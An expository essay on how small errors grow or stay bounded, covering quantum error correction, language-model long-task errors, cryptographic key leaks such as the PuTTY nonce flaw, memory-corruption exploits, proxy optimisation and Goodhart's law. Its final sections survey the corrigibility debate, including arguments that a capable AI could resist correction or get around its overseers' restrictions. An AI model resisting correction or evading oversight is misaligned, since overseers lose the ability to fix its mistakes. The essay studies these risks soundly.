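A processor's physical error rate needs to be well below the threshold for this to help much. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) simulated codes of distance 3 to 17 and found a threshold at a physical error rate of about 0.7 to 0.8 percent. At 0.5 percent, not far below the threshold, increasing the distance from 3 to 17 cut the logical error rate only about fifteenfold, which corresponds to a Λ of about 1.5. Above about 3 percent, the logical error rate approached one half for codes of every size.

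Recent hardware does much better than that simulated example. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, 2026) reports a Λ of 12 (+3/−2) on Helios-1, Quantinuum's trapped-ion processor. The lowest logical error rate was about five in a million. If Λ stayed at 12, going from distance 3 to distance 17 would cut errors by a factor of 36 million.

Nobody has yet shown that it would stay there. For logical operations on two qubits, rather than storage, Lavasani reports a Λ of 9, with an uncertainty of +8 and −3. This estimate compares only distances 3 and 5, so it doesn't show whether the improvement continues in larger codes. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) also found that errors fell with distance on an IBM processor available to customers over the internet, though the result is for selected patches of the chip.

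### Long tasks done by language models

A language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, can make more errors per step as a task goes on. People often assume that the error rate is constant, so that the chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p*^*t*, where *p* is the model's accuracy on one step. On that assumption, a model that is 99 percent accurate has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is 99.9 percent accurate has an even chance of completing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption with a task that needs no planning. Models were given a list that assigned a number to each of many words, then received one word per turn and had to give the running total. Most were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of still being right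 after 15 turns. The error rate per step had risen, partly because the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models were also affected by their earlier mistakes, but Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were not. In a separate test with no intermediate turns, GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80 percent of the time, which is about one error per 10,000 additions if they are spread evenly. Taking a majority vote over several attempts only slightly increased the length of task that models could complete. The step counts are dated because they come from 2025 models, and whether earlier errors lead to more errors has to be measured again for each new model.

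### Measuring which regime a system is in

The error per step is not enough to predict how errors will combine, since it is 1 mm in every row of the table above. A simple test is to double the number of steps. Going from the 100 steps in the table's last column to 200 would leave the total error at 10 mm when *g* is 0.9, double it to 200 mm when *g* is 1, and raise it from 138 metres to about 1,900 kilometres when *g* is 1.1.

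This test can mislead if the steps themselves get harder over time. Deliberately introducing a small error and comparing the result with an otherwise identical run is more informative. *g* is below 1 if the inserted error shrinks over the following steps, and above 1 if it grows. Sinha and colleagues rewrote models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models' accuracy fell somewhat even with a perfect history, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, so the errors themselves also reduced it.

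For a system that corrects its own errors, it is useful to measure whether more protection helps. Quantum engineers estimate Λ by dividing the error rate at one code distance by the rate at the next larger one. *Surface code scaling on heavy-hex superconducting quantum processors* (2025) explains that below the threshold, Λ should be above 1 and stay about the same over a range of distances. A single ratio above 1 is weaker evidence, because errors too rare to matter in small codes may limit larger ones.

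Grid engineers would not trip power plants across a country to measure a growth factor, so they use models and the small disturbances that happen anyway. For each remaining plant, Albustami and Taha's method adds up the shares of margin that a given event would use. If the total stays below 1 at every plant, no further plant should trip in the next second or so. In their simulations, no plant that the method cleared tripped within that time. But the method covers only the events on the operator's list, and it depends on knowing the relay settings, some of which were wrong in Spain. Large, rapid voltage swings are a cruder warning sign that doesn't require a model. EPRI, a power research institute, notes that they indicate that voltage control is not working well, and Spain had them throughout the morning.

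The measurement also has to come from where the failure would start. Just before the Granada trip, the 400 kV network there was at 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit. But relays often measure the voltage on the other side of a transformer, where it can be too high even when the main network looks normal. A reassuring result also stops being valid when conditions change. The Spanish grid's growth factor was probably lower at nine that morning than at half past twelve.

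## When one small defect breaks a whole system

Engineers can multiply a voltage disturbance on a power grid by a growth factor and compare the result with a limit, because the result is still a voltage. Software mistakes often can't be measured this way. One wrong byte may do nothing, or it may let a stranger take over the computer, and the number of wrong bytes doesn't show which will happen. Security engineers are therefore wary of calling a defect small, especially when someone is looking for a way to exploit it.

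### Harmless failures

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote about this distrust in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* (2008). He defines a harmless failure as something odd that an adversary can make a system do but that causes no direct harm. His first example comes from Schneier, who noticed that a company selling ant farms would mail a tube of live ants to any address written on a card. Felten thinks a good security engineer will be irritated by this and remember it, even though it is hard to see what damage anyone could do with it, because a clever adversary can often combine harmless failures into something dangerous.

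A reader of the post gave the example of a notorious spammer who told reporters that people could simply delete his emails. People then entered his postal address on hundreds of websites that sent out catalogues. One unwanted catalogue is harmless, but he got so many that they overwhelmed him.

Felten's main example is the internet domain donotreply.com. Companies that didn't want replies to their automatic emails often used a made-up sender address at that domain. But the domain belonged to Chet Faliszek, a programmer in Seattle, according to the consumer affairs blog Consumerist. When a company had the wrong address for a customer, the mail system sent a failure notice to the made-up address, sometimes with a copy of the original email. So Faliszek received bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. He had mostly stopped alerting the companies because they kept threatening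 to sue him.

Felten sees two ways the companies could have avoided this. They could have thought carefully about what mail might go to the address and realised that some of it was sensitive. Or they could have decided that mail shouldn't go to a stranger's domain, without working out what harm it might do. He prefers the second because it doesn't depend on anyone being clever. It would also have been easy, since an internet standard reserves domain names such as example.com so that nobody can register them for private use.

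Felten claims that the second way always protects you, but it only works against failures somebody has noticed. Another reader suggested that the companies had never imagined a failure, because they had told people not to reply and assumed nobody would. Large programs also have more oddities than their makers have time to remove, so engineers must judge which ones matter.

### Random numbers in digital signatures

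That judgement is especially difficult when the defect is invisible in normal use. A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a particular private key. In ECDSA, one of the most popular signature schemes, the signer's computer picks a new random number *k* for every signature, and that number satisfies

*k* = *z* + *h* × *x* (mod *q*)

- *x* is the private key.
- *z* and *h* are numbers that anyone can calculate from the signed message.
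- *q* is a fixed public number, and "mod *q*" means that the arithmetic wraps around at *q*, as the hours on a clock wrap around at twelve.

Someone who sees one signature has one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *x*. Each further signature adds an equation but also a new unknown, its own *k*, so he is always one equation short.

If the computer uses the same *k* twice, he has two equations and only two unknowns:

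*k* = *z* + *h* × *x* (mod *q*)

*k* = *z*′ + *h*′ × *x* (mod *q*)

Subtracting one from the other removes *k* and leaves the private key:

*x* = (*z* − *z*′) / (*h*′ − *h*) (mod *q*)

Suppose the private key is 7 and the computer uses the random number 50 for two signatures. The public numbers might be *z* = 29 and *h* = 3 for the first signature, and *z*′ = 15 and *h*′ = 5 for the second. The attacker recovers the key by calculating (29 − 15) / (5 − 3) = 7. The same method works on real keys, which have dozens of digits.

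A single repetition therefore reveals the whole key, which lets an attacker sign anything in the owner's name. Both signatures are valid, so an ordinary test would not detect the problem. A repetition can happen by accident. For example, if an administrator restores a virtual machine (a simulated computer) twice from the same saved copy, its random number generator may start from the same point both times.

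The random numbers don't have to repeat for an attacker to recover the key. PuTTY, a program for logging in to remote computers, generated these numbers badly for one type of key, NIST P-521. Bäumer (2024), in *CVE-2024-31497*, reported that the first nine bits of every such number were zero, and that an attacker could work out the private key from about 60 signatures.

A rough count explains why the attacker needs about 60 signatures. For this type of key, each signature gives him an equation between 521-bit numbers. It also introduces a new *k*, of which he knows nine bits and is missing 512. Each signature therefore reveals about nine bits of information about the key. After 58 signatures he has about 522 bits, just more than the 521 he needs.

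A malicious server could collect these signatures from users who logged in to it, but an eavesdropper could not, because PuTTY sent them over an encrypted connection. Some people had also made signatures public by using their keys to sign software changes on sites such as GitHub. Several other programs, including FileZilla and WinSCP, contained the faulty code. Updating the software did not make the old keys safe, since anyone with about 60 earlier signatures from one key could still calculate it. Users had to stop using those keys and remove them from every server that accepted them.

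Aranha, Novaes and colleagues (2020), in *LadderLeak*, recovered keys from a leak of less than one bit per signature. Some versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, took a slightly different amount of time depending on the first bit of *k*. By measuring these differences, the researchers could read that bit correctly more than 99 percent of the time. They say that earlier methods could not have exploited so small a leak. In a 2021 talk, Aranha and colleagues listed what the main stage of their calculation required for two of the smaller types of key:

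| Type of key | Leak per signature | Signatures used | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| sect163r1 | 2 bits | 1,024 | 2 hours |
| sect163r1 | 1 bit | 8.4 million | 7 hours |
| sect163r1 | 1 bit, wrong 2.7 percent of the time | 16.8 million | 42 hours |
| P-192 | 1 bit | 537 million | 113 hours |
| P-192 | 1 bit, wrong 1 percent of the time | 34 billion | 52 hours |

The times come from different computers and are only a rough guide, so the numbers of signatures are more informative. For the smaller key, reducing the leak from two bits to one meant using about 8,000 times as many signatures.

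The attacker gets the whole key in every row, so the owner's loss is the same. A smaller flaw only means more work for the attacker, which can make the attack impractical but doesn't reduce the loss if it succeeds. Bäumer relies on this when he says that PuTTY's random numbers were also slightly biased for other types of key, but far too little for known attacks to work.

He sensibly adds that this does not allow for future advances in code-breaking. Mathematicians defined the problem behind these attacks in 1996, and people have been finding better ways to solve it ever since. Unlike a crack in an aircraft, a leak can become more dangerous because of new research alone. One that was small enough to be safe one year can be dangerous the next, even though nobody has touched the software.

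### A one-byte error

Engineers can calculate how many signatures an attacker needs to exploit a biased random number, but errors in a computer's memory are harder to judge. In July 2014 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, described a flaw in the GNU C Library, a collection of basic routines that most Linux programs use. When the library prepared a certain file name, it reserved one byte too few and wrote a single zero byte just past the end of that space.

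In *CVE-2014-5119 glibc __gconv_translit_find() exploit*, Ormandy (2014) recalls saying that an attacker could probably exploit the flaw. Many people doubted this because the attacker could not choose the value of the byte written out of bounds, and modern systems had protections against this kind of error. Others downgraded the flaw's severity and made little progress on fixing it. In August he published a working demonstration that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine.

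The demonstration was, in his words, "fiendishly difficult" to build. Ubuntu's *CVE-2014-5119* (2014) notes that it failed on some versions of Ubuntu because the path to a certain directory happened to have an even number of characters. Ubuntu's engineers did not rely on this luck, because they thought there were probably other ways to exploit the flaw.

Even the official severity scores differed. NVD's *CVE-2014-5119*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, rates the flaw as easy to exploit over a network but able to do only partial damage. Red Hat, another Linux company, had rated it as moderately difficult to exploit, and only by someone already using the machine, but able to do complete damage.

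Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), explains how such a small error can have such large effects. A programmer has in mind an ideal machine with a limited set of states, and writes a program that imitates it on a general-purpose computer. But the computer's memory can hold a vast number of patterns that don't correspond to any of those states. Dullien calls these patterns "weird states".

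When an error puts a program into a weird state, the program usually keeps running, but applies its normal steps to data they were not designed for. An attacker can then control which steps run, and in what order, through the input he sends next. In effect, he is programming an unintended computer, which security researchers call a weird machine. The original error only has to put the program into the first weird state. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary published by the Association for Computing Machinery, notes that this misbehaviour is repeatable and reliable, unlike most accidental crashes.

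Dullien illustrates this with a tiny program that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under its own password. When someone sends the right password, the program returns the secret and deletes it. He writes the program in two ways and imagines an attacker who can stop it once, at any moment, and flip any single bit in its main memory.

One version keeps its records in linked lists, where each record contains the address of the next. The attacker changes one of these addresses by a single bit, so the program starts reading one place away from where it should and treats parts of two neighbouring records as a whole one. He then sends a few ordinary requests that make the program overwrite another user's password with a number he can predict, and uses that number to collect the secret.

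The other version keeps its records in a plain table and searches it from the beginning each time. The table contains no addresses, so a flipped bit can only alter a stored password or secret. Dullien proves that flipping a bit helps an attacker no more than sending up to 10,000 extra requests would. There are about 4.3 billion possible passwords, so 10,000 extra guesses give the attacker roughly a 1 in 430,000 chance of guessing a particular one.

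This bound on the harm from a one-bit error holds even if someone picks the worst possible bit at the worst possible time. The harm from the same error has no useful bound in the version with linked lists. An engineer who knows that one bit is wrong knows little about the danger unless she also knows how the program uses that bit.

The safer program is slower, because it may have to look through all 5,000 records. Dullien's proof also covers only one flipped bit in a very small program, and he says proofs of this kind are extremely difficult for complex systems. He lists several well-known cases in which much of the security community wrongly thought attackers could not exploit a memory error.

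### Chance and search

A program can run for years without entering a weird state, because random inputs cover only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about the risks of AI, gives the example of a system that accepts a kilobyte of input at a time in his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2,400. In the example, 10^100 of them make the system misbehave.

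That is an enormous number of bad inputs, many more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the chance that a random input is bad is only

10^100 / 10^2,400 = 10^−2,300

If the system had received a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang, it would have processed about 4 × 10^26 of them, and the chance that even one was bad would still be less than one in 10^2,270. Random testing therefore has practically no chance of revealing the flaw, but an adversary who understands the system may find a bad input quickly.

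For example, suppose that an input is bad if it contains the right values in 955 particular bytes, which gives about the same odds. Someone who can read the program and work out those values needs only one attempt. Someone who cannot read it may still succeed if he can tell when he is getting closer, perhaps because the program takes slightly longer each time another byte is right. He can then find the bytes one at a time, with at most 256 attempts for each, or 955 × 256 = 244,480 in total, which takes a quarter of a millisecond at a billion attempts a second. With no knowledge of the program and no hints, he would do no better than chance.

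Small leaks of information are valuable to an attacker even when they do no damage themselves. One of Felten's readers described a system that refuses requests for nonexistent files faster than requests for secret ones. Most programmers would hardly notice the difference, but an outsider can use it to learn which secret files exist.

Yudkowsky concludes that selection, meaning any systematic force that favours particular outcomes, matters more than whether there is an enemy. Such a force can push a system into states its designers never imagined, even if nobody wishes them harm. For example, thousands of travellers looking for cheap flights will soon find the one ticket an airline has mispriced. A machine that maximises a slightly wrong goal can find mistakes in that goal in much the same way.

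This seems to explain why rare flaws come to light, but the searcher's aims still matter. Travellers comparing prices are unlikely to discover how to steal the airline's customer records, because they aren't trying to. An attacker looks for the most damaging flaw, hides what he finds, and looks for another when the airline repairs it.

Some engineers doubt that security needs a special way of thinking, and for moderately rare flaws they have a point. One of Felten's readers models accidental failures as if they were deliberate attacks. He argued that anyone who works with complicated systems knows that a few billion chance events will produce failures more devious than any human could devise. A system that handles a billion inputs a second handles about 3 × 10^16 in a year, so random inputs will probably trigger a flaw that affects one input in 10^16. But they will never trigger one that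 affects one in 10^2,300, so an engineer who plans only for chance can safely ignore that flaw.

Whether she can rely on such odds also depends on where the randomness comes from. Another reader gave the example of programs that mark the beginning and end of an attachment with a random string of 32 bytes. The programmer may not check whether the attachment contains the same string, because a match by chance is practically impossible. If the program instead builds the string from the time of day and the computer's identity number, an attacker may be able to predict it and put it inside the attachment. The chance of a match may then rise to one in a hundred or more.

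Yudkowsky illustrates relying on fewer assumptions with a system that checks users' passwords. One approach is to store the passwords in a file and try hard to prevent anyone from reading it. Encrypting the file and hiding the key elsewhere forces a thief to find two things, but even seven hidden keys may be useless against a single bug that lets him read the whole disk. A better approach is to store only a hash of each password, the result of a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The system can still check a password by hashing what the user types, but its security no longer depends on nobody ever reading the file.

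Hashing doesn't remove every risk. If someone's password is "password", a thief can hash a list of common passwords and look for a match. Yudkowsky accepts this and would also protect the file, but he doesn't want the system's safety to depend on that protection.

### What an attack costs

In *The worst truism in information security*, Alex Gaynor, a software security engineer, objects to the common saying that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to be perfect. Every large system has flaws, so the saying implies that no system is secure and that anything less than perfection is worthless. He argues that defenders are winning as long as an attack costs more than it would bring in.

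Suppose it would cost a criminal $200,000 to find and exploit a flaw in a company's software, and he could sell the stolen data for $50,000. He would do better to leave the company alone, even though the flaw exists. The company can become safer without removing the flaw by making the attack harder or keeping less valuable data. Gaynor recommends hashing passwords because it makes a stolen file worth less. Yudkowsky also recommends it, but his reasoning is about the designer's assumptions.

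The calculation changes if the criminal can reuse his work. If ten companies run the same software and each has data worth 50,000 dollars, the attack could bring in 500,000 dollars for little more than the original cost. Each company might correctly conclude that it isn't worth attacking by itself and still become a victim. Dullien has a related doubt about defences that rearrange a program's memory at random. They make a first attack harder, but someone who repeatedly attacks the same program may develop methods that work regardless of the arrangement. He prefers defences that detect corrupted memory and quickly stop the program.

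Monitoring can also make an attack harder. If a company is likely to notice an intruder, he has to work more slowly and with more skill. As Gaynor observes, the attacker is then the one who has to be perfect, since a single mistake may give him away.

Defenders can badly misjudge how much effort an attack takes and how much an attacker will make. Gaynor warns that a company prepared for amateurs will be in trouble if the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, takes an interest in it. A spy agency doesn't need to make a profit, and it may value the data far more than a criminal would. He also thinks developers tend to overestimate how hard their defences are to get around, and he would rather have skilled people try to break in than rely on their guesses. The one-byte error supports his view, since Ormandy had a working demonstration within weeks of describing a flaw that others had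 dismissed.

Famous cases like that one are a biased sample, however. Researchers write for years about an apparently trivial flaw that turned out to be disastrous, but hardly anyone writes about one that stayed trivial. Experts also have more incentive to warn about a flaw than to dismiss it, because people remember the expert who dismissed a flaw that attackers later used and forget the many warnings that came to nothing. So neither Ormandy's byte nor Dullien's list of mistaken experts shows how often a one-byte error is dangerous.

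Suppose that only one such error in 200 is exploitable and that the errors are independent. A program with ten errors has about a 5 percent chance of containing at least one exploitable error, and a program with a thousand has a chance of over 99 percent. A low rate is therefore reassuring for a small program but not for a very large one, where a determined attacker can search for the few errors that matter. A security practitioner with more than twenty years' experience guesses, in a post on LessWrong, that few substantial programs could go a year without a payout if somebody offered a million dollars for a flaw. Companies that offer such rewards get some evidence of what a search costs.

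AI is probably making that search cheaper. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on Schneier's website, describes AI systems as getting better at finding and patching flaws in code. If the search in the example above cost 20,000 dollars instead of 200,000, the criminal could profit from a single company. Defenders can search more cheaply too, but they benefit only if they find the flaw and install the repair before someone exploits it. Any judgement that a flaw is too expensive to exploit, including Bäumer's about slightly biased random numbers, therefore needs a date.

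### Compartments and separate privileges

Engineers who can't bound the harm from a flaw, or predict what an attacker will spend, can still limit what he gets. One way is privilege separation, which means dividing a program into parts and giving each part only the access it needs. In an email program, the part that opens attachments doesn't need saved passwords, so it gets no access to them. An attacker who takes over that part through a malicious attachment can't get the passwords unless he also finds a flaw in the barrier between the parts.

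The harm from the error in the GNU C Library depended on a limit of this kind. An attacker who exploited the error could do whatever the affected program had permission to do. Ormandy pointed out that some of the affected programs ran with full administrator's rights by default, so an attacker could use them to control the whole computer. In a program that could only read and write one temporary folder, the same one-byte error would have done much less harm.

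Users can set up compartments too. Someone who used one PuTTY key for twenty servers could lose control of his accounts on all of them if one server was malicious and collected 60 signatures. He could have limited the damage, without knowing anything about random numbers, by making a separate key for each server. The malicious server could then have recovered only the key to his account there, which would have been of almost no use to whoever already controlled that server.

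Yudkowsky suggests a similar limit for an AI system that might improve itself. When someone told him that a system was unlikely to become much more capable overnight, while nobody was watching, he replied that its safety shouldn't depend on such a guess. The designers could have the system measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a fixed amount, until a person had checked the changes. The limit would then hold at any speed of improvement, if the measurement and the suspension worked.

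Compartments also make a system easier to check, because engineers can examine each part separately. Engineers can sometimes remove a whole class of errors instead. The practitioner on LessWrong reports that one type of memory error disappeared from web applications once programmers could no longer manage memory directly. But he found large-scale solutions that made errors impossible for only about 80 percent of web application vulnerabilities.

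The barriers between compartments are also software, so they can have flaws too. A software company that neglects everything behind a barrier makes the same mistake as the engineers who trusted the 737's tear straps. Separation also can't make every part harmless, because one part has to hold the private key, and a one-byte error there can still let an attacker sign anything.

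## Small errors in a goal that is then optimised

Someone who searches hard enough for the best option can run into a rare flaw. For example, the top-scoring design out of a million may be the one whose score is most wrong rather than the best one. In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant argues that optimisation, meaning searching many options for an extreme one, can turn small errors into large ones even if nobody intends any harm.

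Garrabrant's first example uses random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single number has about a 0.003 percent chance of being above 4. (His figure of 0.006 percent also counts numbers below −4.) But among a million numbers, about 32 will be above 4, so the largest is almost certainly above 4.

In Garrabrant's second example, the numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the aim is to pick the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers to choose from, the pick is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1, and replacing 0.499 with 0.501 makes almost no difference. With 10,000, the pick is almost certainly close to 1, but the same change makes it almost certainly close to 0. Garrabrant concludes that people who build strong optimisers need a mathematician's concern for the gap between 99.99 percent and 100 percent, though he doesn't demand certainty that an AI system will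 be safe.

The mistake in the second example completely changes the choice but does little harm. Suppose someone wants the number between 0 and 1 that is furthest from 0.501, but uses 0.499 by mistake. He gets a number near 1, which is about 0.499 away from 0.501. The best available number, near 0, was about 0.501 away, so his choice falls short by only about 0.002.

### When a small error is harmless

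The proxy is the score that people optimise, and the true value is what they care about. If the proxy is within *e* of the true value for every option, the option with the highest proxy score has a true value at most 2*e* below the highest true value available.

To prove this, let *A* be the option with the highest score and *B* the option that is truly best. Write *U* for the proxy score and *V* for the true value. Then

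*V*(*A*) ≥ *U*(*A*) − *e* ≥ *U*(*B*) − *e* ≥ *V*(*B*) − 2*e*

The first and last steps hold because no score is wrong by more than *e*, and the middle one because *A* has the highest score.

Suppose a surveyor rates houses out of 100 and is never wrong by more than one point. A buyer who takes the top-rated house gets one at most two points worse than the best, however many houses she chose from. She loses almost two points if the best house is worth 80 but scores 79, and she buys one that is worth 78.1 but scores 79.1.

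So optimisation doesn't always amplify errors. The bound doesn't depend on the number of options, and the loss goes to zero as *e* does. But the proof requires the limit on the error to hold for every option.

### When the error is small only on average

Now suppose there are a million options with true values from 0 to 100. The proxy is right about all of them except one, which has a true value of 0 but scores 101. The average error is about 0.0001 points. Someone choosing at random has a one in a million chance of picking the bad option, but someone who chooses the highest score is certain to pick it and lose 100 points. The 2*e* bound still holds, but *e* is now 101, so it guarantees only that the loss won't exceed 202.

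If *n* options have an average error of *a*, a single option can have an error as large as *n* × *a*. The loss is at most the error on the chosen option plus the error on the best one, and this sum can't exceed *n* × *a* either. With a million options, the average error alone guarantees a loss of at most two points only if it is no more than two millionths of a point. Random spot checks would probably miss an option with a large error, just as they miss rare bad inputs to a program, so a scoring system that learned from examples can do very well on test data and still lead to a very bad choice.

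A single freak error is an extreme case, and more ordinary errors can be fairly harmless. Suppose the true values and the errors are independent and both follow the bell curve above, so the errors are as large as the differences between the options. The best of a million options typically has a true value of about 4.8. The option with the highest score has a true value of about 3.4 on average, and its score is about 6.8, half of which is error. Choosing by the proxy is still far better than choosing at random, which gives 0 on average, and the result keeps improving as the number of options grows.

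The result is very different if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If the true values stay the same, but every error is at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 0.01/*x*², the average error is only 0.2, compared with 0.8 before.

| Options | Typical best true value | Typical largest error |
|---|---|---|
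| 100 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 120 |

With 100 options, a high score usually means a good option. With a million, the winner is almost always an option with an enormous error, and on average it is hardly better than a random pick. More searching first helps and then undoes its own benefit. (If the true values had an equally heavy tail, more of the high scores would be deserved.)

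Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the developers of general-purpose AI cannot tell in advance where such a turning point lies. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They point out that every trained model falls short of its objective because its capacity, data and computing time are limited, and that the objective is itself only a rough version of what the developers want. Citing recent mathematical results, they warn that under strong optimisation the true value can fall without limit, and they call for a cap on how far developers optimise these systems.

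The argument about training shows that the error is not zero, but the 2*e* bound allows for nonzero errors. The danger comes from large errors on options the system can find. Maier and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody has ruled out such errors. This is a good reason for caution but weak evidence that true value will collapse.

Developers can get some evidence by taking the top-scoring option out of 10, then 100, then 1,000, and measuring each winner's true value with a slower, more reliable method. If the true value stops rising, the search has gone far enough. But developers will see a turning point only once the search has reached it, and in the table the test with 100 options would have been reassuring.

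### Proxies that leave something out

So far the errors have been random. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a systematic error, in which the proxy ignores some of the things that matter. Its model describes the world as a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited. The true value depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some of them.

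They prove that if optimising the proxy settles into a final state, every feature the proxy ignores ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of these features were higher, the optimiser could get a better score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy counts, so the state would not be final.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth illustrates this with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The true value is *x* + *y*, neither can go below zero, and limited resources mean that 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness. Starting from 3 of each, an optimiser can at first raise happiness to about 3.58 without reducing beauty, which increases the true value from 6 to about 6.58. After that, it has to give up beauty to gain happiness. It ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so the true value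 is lower than at the start. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a true value of about 6.64.

Neth points to similar curves that Gao and colleagues found in 2023 when they trained AI systems using a simplified model of what to reward.

The loss from the omission depends on how important the missing feature is and how far it can fall. If a unit of beauty were worth only a tenth as much as a unit of happiness, ignoring beauty would cause a loss of about 0.02. If beauty could also fall to −10, the loss would be about 0.95. A feature with a small weight is safe to ignore only if there is a limit on how far the optimiser can reduce it.

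Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, if an ignored feature can fall far enough, optimising any such proxy can push the true value below any level exactly when a compactness condition holds. The condition is that, whatever level of true value one chooses, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that gains in other features cannot keep making up for reductions in one. In the example with equal weights, letting beauty fall to −10 raises happiness only from 4.25 to 4.32, while the true value drops to about −5.7.

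Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem covers only cases where the lower limits are low enough, and they may not be. Starting from 2 of each feature, the same optimiser raises the true value from 4 to 4.25, even though compactness holds. It is too strong because it excludes any scale of value with a lowest point. Someone could squeeze all the true values into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank. The optimiser would do the same damage, but compactness would no longer hold.

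He proposes a different condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It requires that some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If both are true, optimising the proxy must eventually make things worse than they are now. The condition holds if we start from 3 of each feature, since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails if we start from 2 of each.

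Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is supposed to explain. Once we know that the optimiser will minimise the ignored features, Actual Balance adds only that minimising one of them would be bad. But people can check whether it holds in a particular case. For example, a university department that counts publications can ask whether its research would be worse than today's if the papers had no originality, however many there were. Neth's results also describe only where the optimiser ends up, so the department can't use them to work out how many more papers it can safely demand.

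The remedy Neth finds most plausible is to stop optimising when things start getting worse and then look for a better proxy. People would have to notice whether the true value is rising or falling, but they wouldn't have to measure it exactly. Neth admits that this can be hard if the damage appears late or has other possible causes. The optimiser must also let people stop it.

### Systems that help to correct their errors

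In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a "corrigible" system as one that helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argues that such a system doesn't need to know exactly what people want. Even with a rough idea of their preferences, it can work out that they would want it to understand those preferences better. It would therefore help to improve itself and would build successors that are even more corrigible.

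If this is right, small errors in the system's goal shrink over time, as errors do in a chain whose growth factor is below 1. Christiano compares the usual picture of AI safety to walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall. He thinks a corrigible system would be more like someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to the side leads back to the middle.

The argument assumes that the errors leave the system willing to accept correction. Christiano acknowledges that this would not hold for a system that pursued its own idea of people's long-term good and accepted correction only as a means to that end, because a slight disagreement about values would give it a reason to resist. He prefers systems that act on what their overseer wants in the short term, including a working off switch. He expects a system to predict easily that people don't want it to mislead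 them, and more easily as it becomes more capable.

Christiano concedes that some seemingly small changes to a system would still stop it from being corrigible, so designers have to make those changes unlikely. He also grants that if a system has to learn corrigibility, the learning may fail in unfamiliar situations, and that corrigibility does not protect against this failure.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), develops this last point. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, from the online resources for his book with Nate Soares, argues that training for corrigibility would probably produce only behaviour that resembles it. The resemblance could hold in training but break down once the system became much more capable. The essay also argues that a good problem-solver gets around obstacles, including its overseers' restrictions. Training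 a system to solve harder problems would then work against training it to accept correction.

In an exchange with Christiano that MIRI published in 2018, Yudkowsky had already questioned what "close enough" means. They were discussing a related proposal to build AI systems out of imperfect imitations of people. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with an imitation that behaved exactly like Christiano but with an IQ five points lower. He saw no safety in an imitation that people merely couldn't tell apart from a human, because it might differ in any way that people can't detect. Both errors are small by some measure, but only the first measure limits the harm. Christiano agreed that imperfect imitation was not enough and that his approach needed other ways to detect harmful behaviour, but he didn't think those problems were hopeless.

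*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* illustrates the objection with a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake. The builder fixes leaks and poor handling until the lake tests reveal no more faults. But the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so the builder also needs a theory of how storms and salt water differ from the lake. According to the essay, AI developers lack such a theory, and a corrigible system can't report faults that neither it nor anyone else has noticed. The essay accepts that more testing makes things somewhat safer, but calls this route almost certain to fail. That estimate comes from imagining faults that every test would miss, and the essay acknowledges that this method could exaggerate the risk.

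*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) agrees with the pessimists that many partly learned goals would give a system reasons to avoid further changes. It proposes a way to modify nearly any goal so that the system accepts such changes and still performs as well. If this works in practice, designers could build in a willingness to be corrected instead of hoping that an almost correct goal will include it.

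### Whether computer security is a good guide

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that Yudkowsky relies too much on intuitions from computer security. In that field, a defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training algorithm won't change to defeat a method that gives an AI system good values 99 percent of the time, so Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution.

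He accepts that users may attack a finished system, and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. But he doesn't think the possibility of a future adversary means that developers face one during training. He also thinks perfect resistance is too much to ask, since torture or starvation could make almost any decent person behave badly. He cares more about whether a system tries to avoid situations that would corrupt it. His evidence was that ChatGPT and GPT-4 expressed a preference against being tricked by users into breaking their rules. That is weak evidence, because a system can express a preference without acting on it.

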